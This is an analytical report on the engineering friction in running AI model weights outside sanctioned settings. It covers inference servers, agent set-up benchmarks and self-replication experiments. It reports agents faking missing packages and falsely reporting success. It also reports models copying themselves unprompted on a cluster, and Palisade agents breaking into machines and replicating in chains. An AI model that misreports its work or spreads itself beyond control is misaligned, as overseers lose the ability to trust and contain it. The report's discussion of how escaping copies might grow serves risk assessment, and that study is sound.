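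Such speed has become common. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* lists more than 40 models or model families between January and early November 2026, including Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a version of Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion. The list is the project's own advertisement, so it omits any model supported late. Its dates are also not always release dates. It places DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, two months after that model came out. Still, the list is good evidence that standard tools soon support popular new models.

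Support on the first day can be rough. LMSYS compared SGLang with a rival server, which crashed at startup under some settings and didn't answer requests of more than 200,000 tokens within the time limit. LMSYS had an interest in the result, but its staff acknowledged that they might have missed a setting that would have helped. SGLang needed further work too. On the PyTorch blog, engineers call the launch-day version "only the starting point". By June they had raised its output from about 2,200 tokens per second per GPU to about 11,200, at the same speed for each user, and had fixed bugs that made it unstable. Someone who wants one private copy doesn't need the extra speed but may need the bug fixes.

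Quick support also depends on cooperation. LMSYS thanks DeepSeek for working with it on the launch, and server projects generally need to know a model's design in advance to support it on release day. A thief with a closed company's weights has no such help. Converting the file may be enough if the model resembles a public one, but a design as unusual as V4's would require the kind of work the vLLM and SGLang teams did, unless the thief also has the company's own server program. Standard tools have therefore removed much more friction for open-weight models than for stolen ones.

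### One file for many kinds of hardware

Portable runtimes go further than servers such as vLLM because they don't need a particular maker's GPU. The best known is llama.cpp, which uses a file format called GGUF that holds the weights, usually already quantized, along with the vocabulary and a description of the model's structure. The same file works on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia or AMD GPU, or a Mac, because llama.cpp includes separate routines for each. If a model is too large for the GPU, the user can run some of its layers there and the rest on the processor.

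Someone who runs a model on an ordinary processor needs no GPU driver and no CUDA, so version conflicts between them can't arise. Other people have usually already quantized the model and posted the file. Ollama, a program built around the same approach, also downloads a model by name and starts a server for it, so the user has little to do beyond choosing a model that fits on their machine.

The cost is speed. To produce each token, a program has to read the weights that the token uses from memory, so for one user at a time:

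highest possible tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The 27-billion-parameter model from the first section takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. An ordinary desktop with a memory bandwidth of 80 GB per second can run it at no more than about six tokens per second, and a gaming card with 1,000 GB per second can run it at no more than about 74. Real speeds are lower, but even a few tokens per second may be enough for a program that works overnight.

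Many newer models ease this limit by using only part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it reads about 6.5 GB per token, less than half as much as the 27-billion-parameter model. But it still needs 142 GB to store all its weights, more memory than most desktops have.

Choosing well can still be difficult. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that ten models at four levels of quantization on five devices already make 200 combinations. They also found that quantization speeds a model up only on hardware with built-in support for low-precision numbers, and can slow it down on other hardware, though they tested one method of quantization and others may behave differently. But someone who just wants a working model doesn't need the best of the 200 combinations, and a wrong choice usually makes the model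 slow rather than preventing it from running.

Some new Windows computers come with a small language model and the software to run it, so an attacker doesn't have to set up either. Clark describes a prototype by the security company Dreadnode in which malicious software uses a language model on the victim's own computer. With some help from its author on the tools and instructions, the program used a model called Phi-3-mini to find a badly configured service and gain administrator rights. Most computers have neither a built-in model nor a chip that can run one well, and a model this small is far less capable than the ones that worry Barnett.

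### Compilers

Programmers used to write separate GPU routines for each maker's chips, and often for each generation. Triton, a language and compiler that OpenAI released in 2021, lets them write a routine once in a form of Python and then translates it for Nvidia or AMD hardware. This mainly helps the people who develop inference servers, though users benefit indirectly because servers support new models and chips sooner.

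Compilers haven't replaced chip-specific code in the fastest servers. SGLang's developers wrote parts of their V4 support in TileLang, a tool similar to Triton, but relied on other routines that work only on particular generations of Nvidia chips. One of these routines requires the number of attention heads, which are parallel units within a layer, to be a multiple of 64 on one generation and 128 on the next. The developers add empty heads to reach the required number and discard the extra results. SGLang also supports chips from AMD, Intel, Google and others, but that doesn't show how well large models run on them.

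### Making another copy on a cluster

Cluster orchestration automates the last part of the work, which is starting containers on many machines and keeping them running. In Kubernetes, the most common orchestration system, the user writes a file that lists what should run and how many copies. Kubernetes finds free machines, starts the containers and replaces any that fail. To go from one copy of a model server to three, the user changes a number in the file.

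Self-replication is much easier for some agents than for others. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of self-replication on Kubernetes, distinguishes agents that run on open models from those that use a company's model over the internet. An agent running on an open model has to copy the full weights and its own program to the new location, then start both. An agent using a company's model copies only its program and settings, because the model stays where it is. This kind of copy is quick to make but stops working if the company closes the account.

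Kraljevic told McHugh that H2O.ai packs a model into a container only if it is smaller than about 1 GB, because larger ones can overload the storage that a cluster uses for containers. "You can wait 30–45 minutes," Kraljevic said, and then a full disk takes one of the cluster's machines out of service. H2O.ai's engineers upload larger weights to separate storage, and the server fetches them from there. They have also packaged the whole system, including a small version of Kubernetes, for customers with no cluster and no internet connection. Anyone who wanted to run a model secretly could use the same approach.

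Orchestration helps most when the first copy already works. An insider, or an agent with the right permissions on its developer's cluster, can then start more copies with hardly any engineering work if GPUs are available and no quota prevents it. A thief with a single rented server gains little from orchestration.

### Running BLOOM in 2022 and in 2026

BLOOM illustrates how much these tools have changed. Cottier estimated that about 5,000 people could manage its set-up in 2022. Its 176 billion parameters take 352 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. A user who rented such a server with a working driver in 2022 could not have used vLLM, which appeared in 2023 and added support for BLOOM within a few months.

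| Step | With the usual tools of 2022 | With a vLLM container in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match Python, CUDA and PyTorch | Choose and install each version | Choose a container that suits the driver |
| Find a way to split the model across GPUs | Choose and install a library | Nothing to do |
| Download the weights | Run a separate download | Nothing to do |
| Load the weights onto eight GPUs | Write or adapt a script | Set the number of GPUs |
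| Generate text for several requests | Write or adapt a script | Nothing to do |
| Leave enough memory for the cache | Experiment with the number and length of requests | Lower the maximum length if the server runs out |
| Accept requests over a network | Write or adapt a web program | Nothing to do |
| Connect a chat program or agent | Write code for the server's own format | Change an address and a model name |

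Four of the eight steps have disappeared, and each of the other four is now just a choice or a setting. The count depends on how one divides the work, and it probably overstates the change a little, because by late 2022 programmers had published example scripts for BLOOM that covered several of the steps. But users had to find those scripts and get them working, and the scripts were for one model, while the vLLM command works for hundreds of others.

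BLOOM is also old, which gives the 2026 tools an advantage. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a harder test because it has nine times as many parameters and a much more complicated design, yet users could start it with one command around the time of its release. This strongly supports the view that tools have removed most of the friction, at least for someone with a recent Nvidia server and a public model.

The remaining steps vary in how long they take. If the container is compatible with the driver, the whole process may take little longer than the download. If it isn't, the user still has to diagnose errors like those in the forum threads above. The average time has probably fallen a lot, while the worst cases have improved much less. An actor with several machines to choose from can avoid the worst cases by giving up on a difficult machine and trying another.

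### Model servers left open to the internet

The number of people running a model on their own machine is evidence of how easy the work has become. Nobody can count private installations, but researchers can count those that answer requests from the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning firm Censys, found 175,108 computers running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. China's share was a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026).

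That total covers the whole period, and far fewer were online at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the computers only once, while about 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and produced three-quarters of the sightings. Home internet addresses change, so the scan may have counted some machines twice. But the count leaves out everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, which accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. They are probably the large majority of users.

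Most of the open servers ran small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of the computers, and models of 1 to 7 billion were nearly as common. About 72% of the quantized formats the researchers saw used 4 bits, at which a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 7 GB. SentinelLABS attributes this pattern to the limits of ordinary hardware. The study shows that a great many people can set up a small model. Its findings can't be compared with Cottier's estimate of 5,000, which was for a model more than ten times as large.

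A misuser can also avoid the set-up work by sending requests to somebody else's server. SentinelLABS found about 5,000 that were online 87% of the time on average and had at least one model running. Nearly half of all the computers advertised models that could call other programs, and at least 201 had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. The owner pays for the electricity, and the misuser needs no GPU, driver or container. But a misuser who relies on these servers can use only the models their owners have chosen, and can lose access at any time.

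### Hardware, bandwidth and upkeep

Standard tools don't provide the hardware. V4-Pro's weights would take about 800 GB even if every parameter used only 4 bits, and some use 8. The published command is written for eight data-centre GPUs, which few individuals could afford to buy, though they might rent them. Tools can spread a model over cheaper machines or move part of it into ordinary memory, but the hardware must still hold all the weights, and slower memory makes the model slower.

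Better model designs have done more than tools to reduce the memory needed for long texts. According to the vLLM team, DeepSeek V4's cache takes 9.62 GiB for a text of a million tokens, compared with an estimated 83.9 GiB for a similar model with DeepSeek's previous design. This lowers the hardware barrier, which helps an unsanctioned user as much as any software improvement does.

Moving the weights also takes time. Downloading a 1 TB file takes at least 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, or a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. For a thief copying weights out of a company, the transfer may be the slowest step and the easiest to notice. Containers don't shorten the transfer, but quantizing the weights before sending them would.

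Standard tools also need upkeep. In the thread *Docker nvidia/vllm issue*, a user's container failed to start because it needed a newer driver, and somebody replied that the container was "very old" at three months. The user had already tried a newer container and got the same error. An actor who never changes anything can avoid most of this upkeep, but an agent that moves between machines has to choose a set-up that works on each new host and fix it if it fails.

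## How well AI agents install and repair machine-learning software

People no longer have to choose and fix a set-up themselves. If an AI agent can do it, a thief or misuser who knows nothing about CUDA can delegate the work, and a shortage of skilled people protects very little. In 2026, several research groups measured how well agents do this, though they were not studying theft or misuse. Most wanted agents to set up the code that scientists publish with their papers, which is usually messier than the software that runs a popular model.

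### From a visible GPU to a running program

ResearchEnvBench, which Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, tests agents on 44 repositories, or online folders of code and instructions. All contain AI research code from 2024 or later, and nearly all of it can use a GPU. The agent starts in a container with two Nvidia RTX 4090 cards and a working driver, but no PyTorch and no tools for compiling CUDA code. It can run commands and add files but can't change the project's own code. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the researchers cut off its access and run hidden tests in four stages:

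1. **CPU:** the project's training or inference program runs on the ordinary processor.
2. **CUDA match:** the installed framework, such as PyTorch, suits the driver and can reach the GPU.
3. **One GPU:** the project's program does real calculations on a single GPU.
4. **Two GPUs:** the program trains on both GPUs at once, which means that they have to exchange data.

| Agent program and model | CPU | CUDA match | One GPU | Two GPUs |
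|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 35 of 44 (79.5%) | 19 of 43 (44.2%) | 11 of 32 (34.4%) |
| Claude Code with GLM-4.7 | 16 of 29 (55.2%) | 40 of 44 (90.9%) | 21 of 43 (48.8%) | 12 of 32 (37.5%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 of 29 (51.7%) | 41 of 44 (93.2%) | 18 of 43 (41.9%) | 12 of 32 (37.5%) |
| NexAU with DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 | 16 of 29 (55.2%) | 41 of 44 (93.2%) | 21 of 43 (48.8%) | 11 of 32 (34.4%) |

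The totals differ because some projects can't run on an ordinary processor or on several GPUs. With so few projects, the differences between agents at the later stages could easily be due to chance.

The agents passed the one-GPU test about half as often as the CUDA test. The CUDA test only requires installing a version of PyTorch that is compatible with the driver, and the agents were good at this. The one-GPU test runs the project's own program, so everything else the program needs must also work. Most of the drop probably comes from those other requirements rather than from the GPU, because the agents did only a little better on the CPU, where drivers and CUDA should matter much less.

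The lower scores on two GPUs are harder to interpret because they come from a smaller set of projects. Both GPUs were in one computer, so the test leaves out network problems between machines.

### What the agents missed

Wang and colleagues found three common causes for the failed runs that ended with a missing-module error. They don't say how many failures each one caused.

Compiled operators, such as the mmcv extension described earlier, are the hardest to fix. Agents also failed to provide flash_attn for nano-vllm, a small inference server, and lmcache.c_ops for LMCache, which stores KV caches for inference servers. These two cases are closer than most to running a language model.

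Other programs stopped because they lacked a supporting tool such as wandb or tensorboard, which record training progress. Others mixed frameworks, and an agent would install everything for PyTorch but overlook a step that used JAX or TensorFlow.

A person who sees one of these last two errors can often fix it with a single installation command. The agents never saw the errors from the hidden tests, because the tests ran after the agents had lost access. Their scores therefore depend on both whether they could do the repair and whether they checked their work properly. But someone trying to run a model would see the error and could pass it back to the agent.

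More effort of the same kind didn't help much. NexAU used about 20 times as many tokens as Codex and got the same number of projects running on two GPUs.

### Agents that stop too early

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) gave agents less to start with. Its 51 tasks ran on rented computers with no GPU driver. Agents had administrator rights and 10 to 60 minutes per task, but they couldn't use Docker, the best-known program for running containers. Twenty-five tasks involve AI research code, and the rest cover computer systems and scientific software, some of it more than a decade old. To pass a task, an agent has to produce a set-up that runs a short version of an experiment from the original paper.

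GPT-5.3-Codex completed 51.0% of all 51 tasks and 52.0% of the AI tasks. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 47.1% and 32.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 27.5% of all tasks, Grok 4.20 11.8% and GPT-5.4 Mini 7.8%. The researchers got every task working themselves before including it, so people with the right skills and enough time can do them all.

In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own, and it reported success in 60 of those cases. But 70 of the 102 came from the two weakest models. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped too early in only 17 of their 52 failures, and the other 35 mostly reflect the limits on time and steps, which a thief would not have. Even with more time, some of these runs might not have succeeded, because agents in failed runs were more likely to wait or repeat a command than to read the logs and change their approach.

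In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex stopped early while setting up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently. It installed the method's own library, tested it on a toy model and reported success. But the paper's experiment also needs huggingface_hub, a common package for downloading models, and failed immediately because the package was missing. Installing it is routine once somebody has seen the error.

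The same model could also do much harder repairs. SILT, a data-storage program from 2011, uses parts of a library that newer versions no longer include. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 52 lines of replacement code, changed eight other files and got the program working. GPT-5.4 Mini tried simple substitutions, got stuck and reported that it had only partly succeeded.

Switching to another model helps, but less than one might hope. At least one of the five models completed 32 of the 51 tasks, or 63%. If their failures had been independent, the expected share would have been much higher:

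1 − (0.490 × 0.529 × 0.725 × 0.882 × 0.922) ≈ 0.85

Each number in brackets is one model's failure rate. The gap between 63% and 85% means the models tended to fail on the same tasks, so a patient actor can't rely on a second model to solve what the first could not.

The results also give a rough idea of how many traces an agent leaves. Successful runs contained about six failed commands on average, and unsuccessful ones about thirteen. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing each failure, as in the earlier example, they would miss all six in a successful run about three-quarters of the time.

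### Why installed software may not run

An installer reports success when it has copied the files and found no conflict between the declared versions, but it doesn't start the program. Python loads many packages only when the program reaches the line that imports them, so a missing one may go unnoticed until then. A compiled library may load properly and then fail on its first GPU calculation because it was built for a different generation of chips.

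Stronger checks take longer and require some knowledge of the project, so agents and benchmark designers often settle for weaker ones. Repo2Run, a set-up agent, counts a project as ready once the test program can find the project's tests, even if it hasn't run them.

The choice of check can more than halve a score. EnvBench, a benchmark from 2025, checks Python projects with a program that reads the code and lists any packages it can't find, without running anything. In *SETUPX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that 90% of the projects set up by EnvBench's own tool passed this check, but only 38% passed a stricter one that tried to import the packages inside the container. In ResearchEnvBench, too, Codex had the fewest missing packages on a similar check but the worst score at matching CUDA.

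A successful import doesn't mean that the program works. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures success at three levels. Of 24 C and C++ projects, its agent installed the dependencies for 23, ran the tests for 20 and ran the main program for 17. A single successful command was enough to count at each level, so even the 17 may have had faults elsewhere.

Headline scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. SetupX, the agent built by Zhou and colleagues, set up 92 of 100 Python projects, against 73 for Claude Code. All the agents in this comparison ran on Qwen3.5-Plus, so Claude Code wasn't using one of Anthropic's own models. Two language-model checkers designed by the researchers judged the results. One looked for faults in the finished set-up, and the other decided whether those faults were real. This method is stricter than EnvBench's, but DeployBench's is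 stricter still because it runs a known experiment. SetupX's 92% therefore doesn't show that it is a better agent than GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 51%.

### Packages that the agents made up

Some agents make tests pass without installing the real software they need. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a supervised project report from Uppsala University, describes repositories whose tests need a package that the agent can't obtain, for example because it is on a company's private network. These tests can pass only if the agent invents a replacement for the package or alters the tests.

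In a simple agent program with no countermeasures, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each did this in all 16 of their runs. SetupX and Repo2Run also usually produced fakes, and mostly reported these runs as successful. This probably casts only a little doubt on SetupX's 92%, because when Matter removed components from three real projects but left them available online, SetupX found the genuine ones.

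Adding a rule against replacement packages to SetupX's instructions helped only somewhat. Qwen3.5-Plus still produced fakes in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. In one case the agent quoted the rule and then faked a package anyway, writing that "it's providing the missing dependency that the project requires". A tool for reporting problems made no difference on its own, because neither model used it. In the simple agent program, Matter combined an explicit ban, the reporting tool and an automatic end to the run once the agent had reported, and neither model faked a package in 16 runs. The experiment covered only two models and two impossible repositories, so other cases may turn out differently.

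The fakes inflate benchmark scores but are of little use to somebody who wants a working model. An empty package might pass a small test, but it can't do the calculations that produce an answer. For SILT, however, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a replacement that works, and DeployBench rightly counted it as a success. Someone running a model without permission doesn't care whether a missing routine came from its official source, and a slow substitute may be good enough.

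### More time and shared fixes

Agents do much better when they can see what went wrong and try again. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 96 Python projects. When the model wrote an installation script without seeing it run, it succeeded on 9, even with five attempts at each. Inside HerAgent, which ran the script, read the errors and used them to revise the script, GPT-5 succeeded on 42 with one attempt at each. Both figures rely on EnvBench's weak check, so they don't show how many programs worked.

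In November, Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) reported a similar effect in *EnvAgent*. They had agents write Dockerfiles, which contain the instructions for building a container, for 54 projects in seven programming languages. Their new benchmark is also called EnvBench but is unrelated to the earlier one. Codex and Claude Code produced an average of 23.5 containers that built and ran, while EnvAgent produced 43.5 with the same four models. The researchers chose cheap, older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, so that a strong model wouldn't hide the effect of the agent program.

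Part of the gain came from spending longer on each project. With Claude Opus 4, Claude Code spent an average of 84 seconds per project and got 25 running, while EnvAgent spent 43 minutes and got 49 running. The average cost rose from $0.58 to $10.50. The increase would matter little to somebody who needs only one working set-up, as it is less than the price of fifteen minutes on the eight-GPU server that Modular describes.

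SetupX adds a store of past fixes. Each entry holds the signs of an error, an explanation, the commands that fixed it and a record of how often the advice has worked. SetupX set up 92 of the 100 projects with the store and 82 without it. Zhou and colleagues had removed any entries from the test projects, so the gain came from fixes found in other projects. Many agents can share one store and adapt its fixes to new projects, while a person can copy the recipes discussed earlier only for the same task.

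When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Opus 4.6, SetupX still set up 92 projects, at more than ten times the cost. The remaining eight may be hard for any model, or the checkers may have misjudged some of them. A modest model in a well-designed agent program can do much of this work. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through text commands, also attributes performance to the whole system rather than to the model alone.

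### How quickly the scores go out of date

ResearchEnvBench tested models from late 2025, and DeployBench's results came out in June 2026, so both sets of scores probably understate what agents can do now.

Results on an older benchmark give some idea of how fast this can change. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked agents to reproduce the results of published papers from their accompanying code. The hardest version includes managing the code's software dependencies. The Claude Code agent scored 47% with Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and 78% with Claude Opus 4.5, according to the page *Claude Code* on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Some of the remaining errors were grading mistakes. After correcting them, Sayash Kapoor announced on 3 December 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that the benchmark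 no longer posed a challenge.

Nadgir, Siegel and Narayanan (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, warn against reading too much into a result like this, because a high score can hide shortcuts and doesn't show how reliable an agent is or how well it copes with different tasks. They add that such scores don't measure how much an agent and a person can achieve together. That matters here because a misuser with no engineering skill can still tell an agent that the program has crashed.

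Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on CORE-Bench but 42% on ResearchEnvBench with one GPU, so the newer benchmark is probably harder. Even so, current models very likely do much better on it than those of late 2025.

### From research code to a popular model

Most research code has few users, and its authors may have stopped maintaining it. DeployBench also rules out containers, which most people would try first for a popular model. The compiled operators that caused agents to fail in ResearchEnvBench are less of a problem for popular models, because the official containers for inference servers normally include them prebuilt.

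It is also easier to check whether a language model works, because the user can send it a question and see whether the answer makes sense. This is roughly the strict test that the agents in the benchmarks failed to carry out themselves. Agents that stop too early or invent packages should cause less trouble here, since the user will soon notice that the model doesn't answer.

For these reasons, agents can probably start a popular model on suitable hardware far more often than the 40% to 50% that the best of them managed with research code. The benchmarks don't measure this directly, so the true rate could be anywhere from moderately higher to nearly 100%. Someone misusing an open-weight model probably no longer needs a skilled person for the remaining work. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or another open model could do it, and no company could cut off access.

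Skill at installing packages doesn't make up for missing administrator rights. These benchmarks don't test that problem, because agents in DeployBench had those rights and agents in ResearchEnvBench started with a working driver.

Running a company's stolen weights may be harder than running the research code in these benchmarks. The research code is public, comes with at least some instructions, and was included only if the researchers thought it could run. A stolen model may need private packages that the thief didn't copy, like those missing from the impossible repositories in Matter's experiments. GPT-5.3-Codex replaced the missing part of SILT with 52 lines of code, but replacing a private inference server could take many thousands.

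## Where self-replication experiments fail

Self-replication experiments measure how often an agent can get a large language model running, which the benchmarks for research code don't. The agent has to put a model on a second machine, start an inference server there and get an answer from it. Researchers run these experiments mainly to find out whether AI systems could spread beyond human control. Some researchers also counted how many runs reached each stage, which makes it possible to look only at what happened after the agent got into the second machine. The counts from that point on give a rough value for the third term in the first section's formula, the chance of a working set-up.

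In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research published the most detailed counts in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Earlier tests covered only parts of the process.

### Tests before 2026

For RepliBench, Black and colleagues wrote 86 separate tasks in 2025 and tried them on five leading models. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many parts of it and were improving rapidly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, if one allows ten tries at each task and counts a single success as a pass. That is a generous standard. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will pass about half the time:

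1 − (1 − 0.07)^10 ≈ 0.52

The tasks were also separate, so an agent never had to start a server on a machine that it had prepared itself.

Pan and colleagues tested complete self-replication in 2025, giving agents direct access to the target. Air and colleagues report that an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts. Some of Pan's agents also coped with machines that lacked software or hardware they needed, an early sign that agents could repair a set-up as well as follow instructions.

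*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, the Kubernetes study mentioned earlier, focused on whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. More than half of the models tried to when their work on the cluster put them under pressure. We can learn little about engineering friction from this result, because Kubernetes automates most of the steps in starting another copy.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported that its measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its tests.

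### From full access to a working copy

Palisade's agents started on one machine, gained administrator rights on a second and then had to set up a model there. The open-weight models copied their own weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of the Claude and GPT models private, so those models copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model that takes up about 119 GB. All the agents used vLLM to serve the copied model.

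The table tracks each model from the moment it had full access. It excludes runs in which the model refused the task or never gained full access.

| Model | Full access | Copied the weights | Started the server | Got an answer | Answers as a share of runs with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 | 19% |
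| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 | 83% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none had the weights |

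The three Claude models failed at different points. Opus 4 nearly always found the model's files but copied them to the target in only 8 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 usually copied the files and launched the server, but got no answer in 20 of the 26 runs where it launched the server. Opus 4.6 failed to start the server in one run and failed to get an answer in five.

Copying a large file takes time and bandwidth but not much knowledge of machine learning, so the last column is a better measure of skill with the software. By that measure, Opus 4.5 was no better than Opus 4, though the older model's figure rests on only eight runs. Almost all of Opus 4.5's overall improvement came from copying the weights more reliably. Performance on the software stages improved very sharply three months later, with Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models improved similarly. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had the weights in place 42 times between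 them and never got an answer, while GPT-5.4 got one in 12 of 29 cases.

The difference between the number of servers started and the number that answered supports few conclusions. Every server GPT-5.4 started worked, but 17 times it didn't start one. Opus 4.5 started many servers that never answered. One model may install everything before launching, while another may launch early and then try to fix the errors. The counts also don't distinguish a server that crashed from one that the agent gave up on while it was still loading. The Claude and GPT models were instructed not to stop until the new copy was working, so the tendency to stop early that DeployBench found should have mattered less here.

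The overall success rates don't fully show where runs failed. Air and colleagues report that Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both produced a working copy in 33% of the runs they didn't refuse, but Qwen lost more runs before it had full access and fewer afterwards. Once it had access, Qwen, which is small enough to run on one data-centre card, succeeded in 16 of 28 runs (57%), compared with 35% for GPT-5.4. The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-5.4, which had to install a much larger model and worked as a single agent, while Qwen handed the set-up to a second agent.

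Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 35 runs, or 83% (95% confidence interval about 67% to 92%). This result helps estimate how often agents can start a popular model. From the evidence in the previous section, we could conclude only that they probably do so far more often than they get research code running. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so newer models can probably do better.

### Full context windows and interrupted transfers

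The open-weight models had their own difficulty handing over the work. When the first agent had full access, it was supposed to start a second one to copy and install the model, but Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did this in only 15 of 30 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 10 of 25. These failures come from how the researchers divided the task, so they shouldn't count as engineering friction. Once Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had copied the weights, it got an answer all nine times.

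Air and colleagues write that when a run failed after the second agent had started, the usual cause was a full context window or a transfer that timed out "rather than capability limits". The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Commands, installation logs and error messages take up space in it, and an agent that runs out of space can lose track of the task or stop. The researchers had introduced the second agent so that the installation could begin with an empty window.

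Their explanation fits some of the results better than others. Interrupted transfers can't account for the 11 of the 27 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B failed to start the server, because all 27 had already copied the weights. In those 11 runs, the agent may have filled its context window or made ordinary installation mistakes. The explanation also doesn't cover the Claude and GPT models, which worked without a second agent.

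It's also debatable whether a full context window is a separate problem from limited capability. A skilled engineer reads only the line of a log that matters. An agent that works this way will fill its window much more slowly than one that prints the whole log, tries a poor fix and prints it again. Long, unhelpful error messages are a large part of what makes this work hard for people, and they seem to slow agents too, though in a different way. But developers can fairly easily reduce the problem by giving the agent a longer window, shortening the logs automatically or starting a fresh agent with a summary, none of which requires a more capable model.

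Transfers are even easier to deal with. At 1 gigabit per second, 119 GB takes at least 16 minutes to copy, which may exceed an agent program's time limit for a single command. Some agents, on their own initiative, avoided the copy by downloading the same weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. Opus 4.6 did this most often, which may be part of why it never failed at this stage. The shortcut works only for open-weight models.

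### What the test machines had in common

In most of Palisade's runs, the agent's own machine and the target were two containers on one GPU server, so they had the same driver and kind of GPU. The agent also had full administrator rights and enough disk space for the weights. The experiment therefore left out the driver conflicts described in the first section, along with cards that have too little memory and chips from other makers. It mostly tested the Python packages, the server and its settings.

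The uniform machines do make the failures easier to interpret. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded on some runs and failed on others with targets that were practically identical, so nothing about the target made success impossible. The difference must have come from what the agent did, or from the wording of its instructions, which the researchers varied. An agent in this position can simply try again. With a 59% chance of success once the weights are in place, and if the tries are independent, three of them succeed about 93% of the time:

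1 − (1 − 0.59)^3 ≈ 0.93

Air and colleagues estimate that a suitable GPU rents for $1 to $2 an hour and that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, so three tries would cost a few dollars. But repeating the same steps would not help on a machine with the wrong driver.

In one further run, the researchers replaced these identical containers with four ordinary virtual machines, without Docker, rented from three companies. The machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single instruction on the first machine, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to the second, and each new copy did the same until the model had reached the fourth, in 2 hours and 41 minutes altogether. Three of the machines had an A100 and the last an H100, so the software had to work on two generations of Nvidia card. One successful chain is not enough to estimate a success rate. All four machines also ran Ubuntu,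 the version of Linux that most machine-learning instructions assume, and companies that rent out GPUs usually install the driver for their customers.

### Copies of copies

A copy made by an agent might be less able to make another, even though its weights are the same, because it starts from whatever folders, scripts and package versions the previous agent left behind. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the machines that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had set up and started further rounds from them.

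| Round | Full access | Copied the weights | Started the server | Got an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| First copy | 107 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Second copy | 90 | 16 | 12 | 6 |

Success after full access fell from 30% to 9% and then 7% across rounds. With the weights in place, the agent on the original machine got an answer every time, while agents on copied machines did so in 16 of 38 runs, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. An untidy set-up may explain it, but the researchers also used different targets in each round and sometimes counted a later copy as working only if it launched the next agent. The rate of gaining access barely fell, so the problem was mainly in copying and installation.

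A low success rate doesn't stop a population of copies from growing if each one can keep trying. The average number of new copies that each copy makes is

attempts per copy × chance of success per attempt

and the population grows when this is above 1. In the last round, 6% of all the runs that the model didn't refuse ended in a working copy, so each copy would need about 17 attempts. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, that is somewhere between 8 and 17 hours of work. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant in which companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder. The delay from engineering friction would be useful only to a defender who is much faster than that. The sum assumes an endless supply of suitable machines, though, and the researchers think such machines are scarce.

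*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) supports the point about repeated tries. The researchers released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, into an isolated virtual network. It ran on an AI model small enough for a single GPU. They scored installation separately from the break-in, and to pass, an agent had to put its code on the new machine, install the code's dependencies and launch an independent copy. They found that individual agents were unreliable at breaking in, but that many active copies could keep returning to a difficult machine until one succeeded. Their argument about persistence concerns break-ins, and it applies to installation only where failures vary from one try to the next, as they did in Palisade's containers.

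### Unfamiliar hardware

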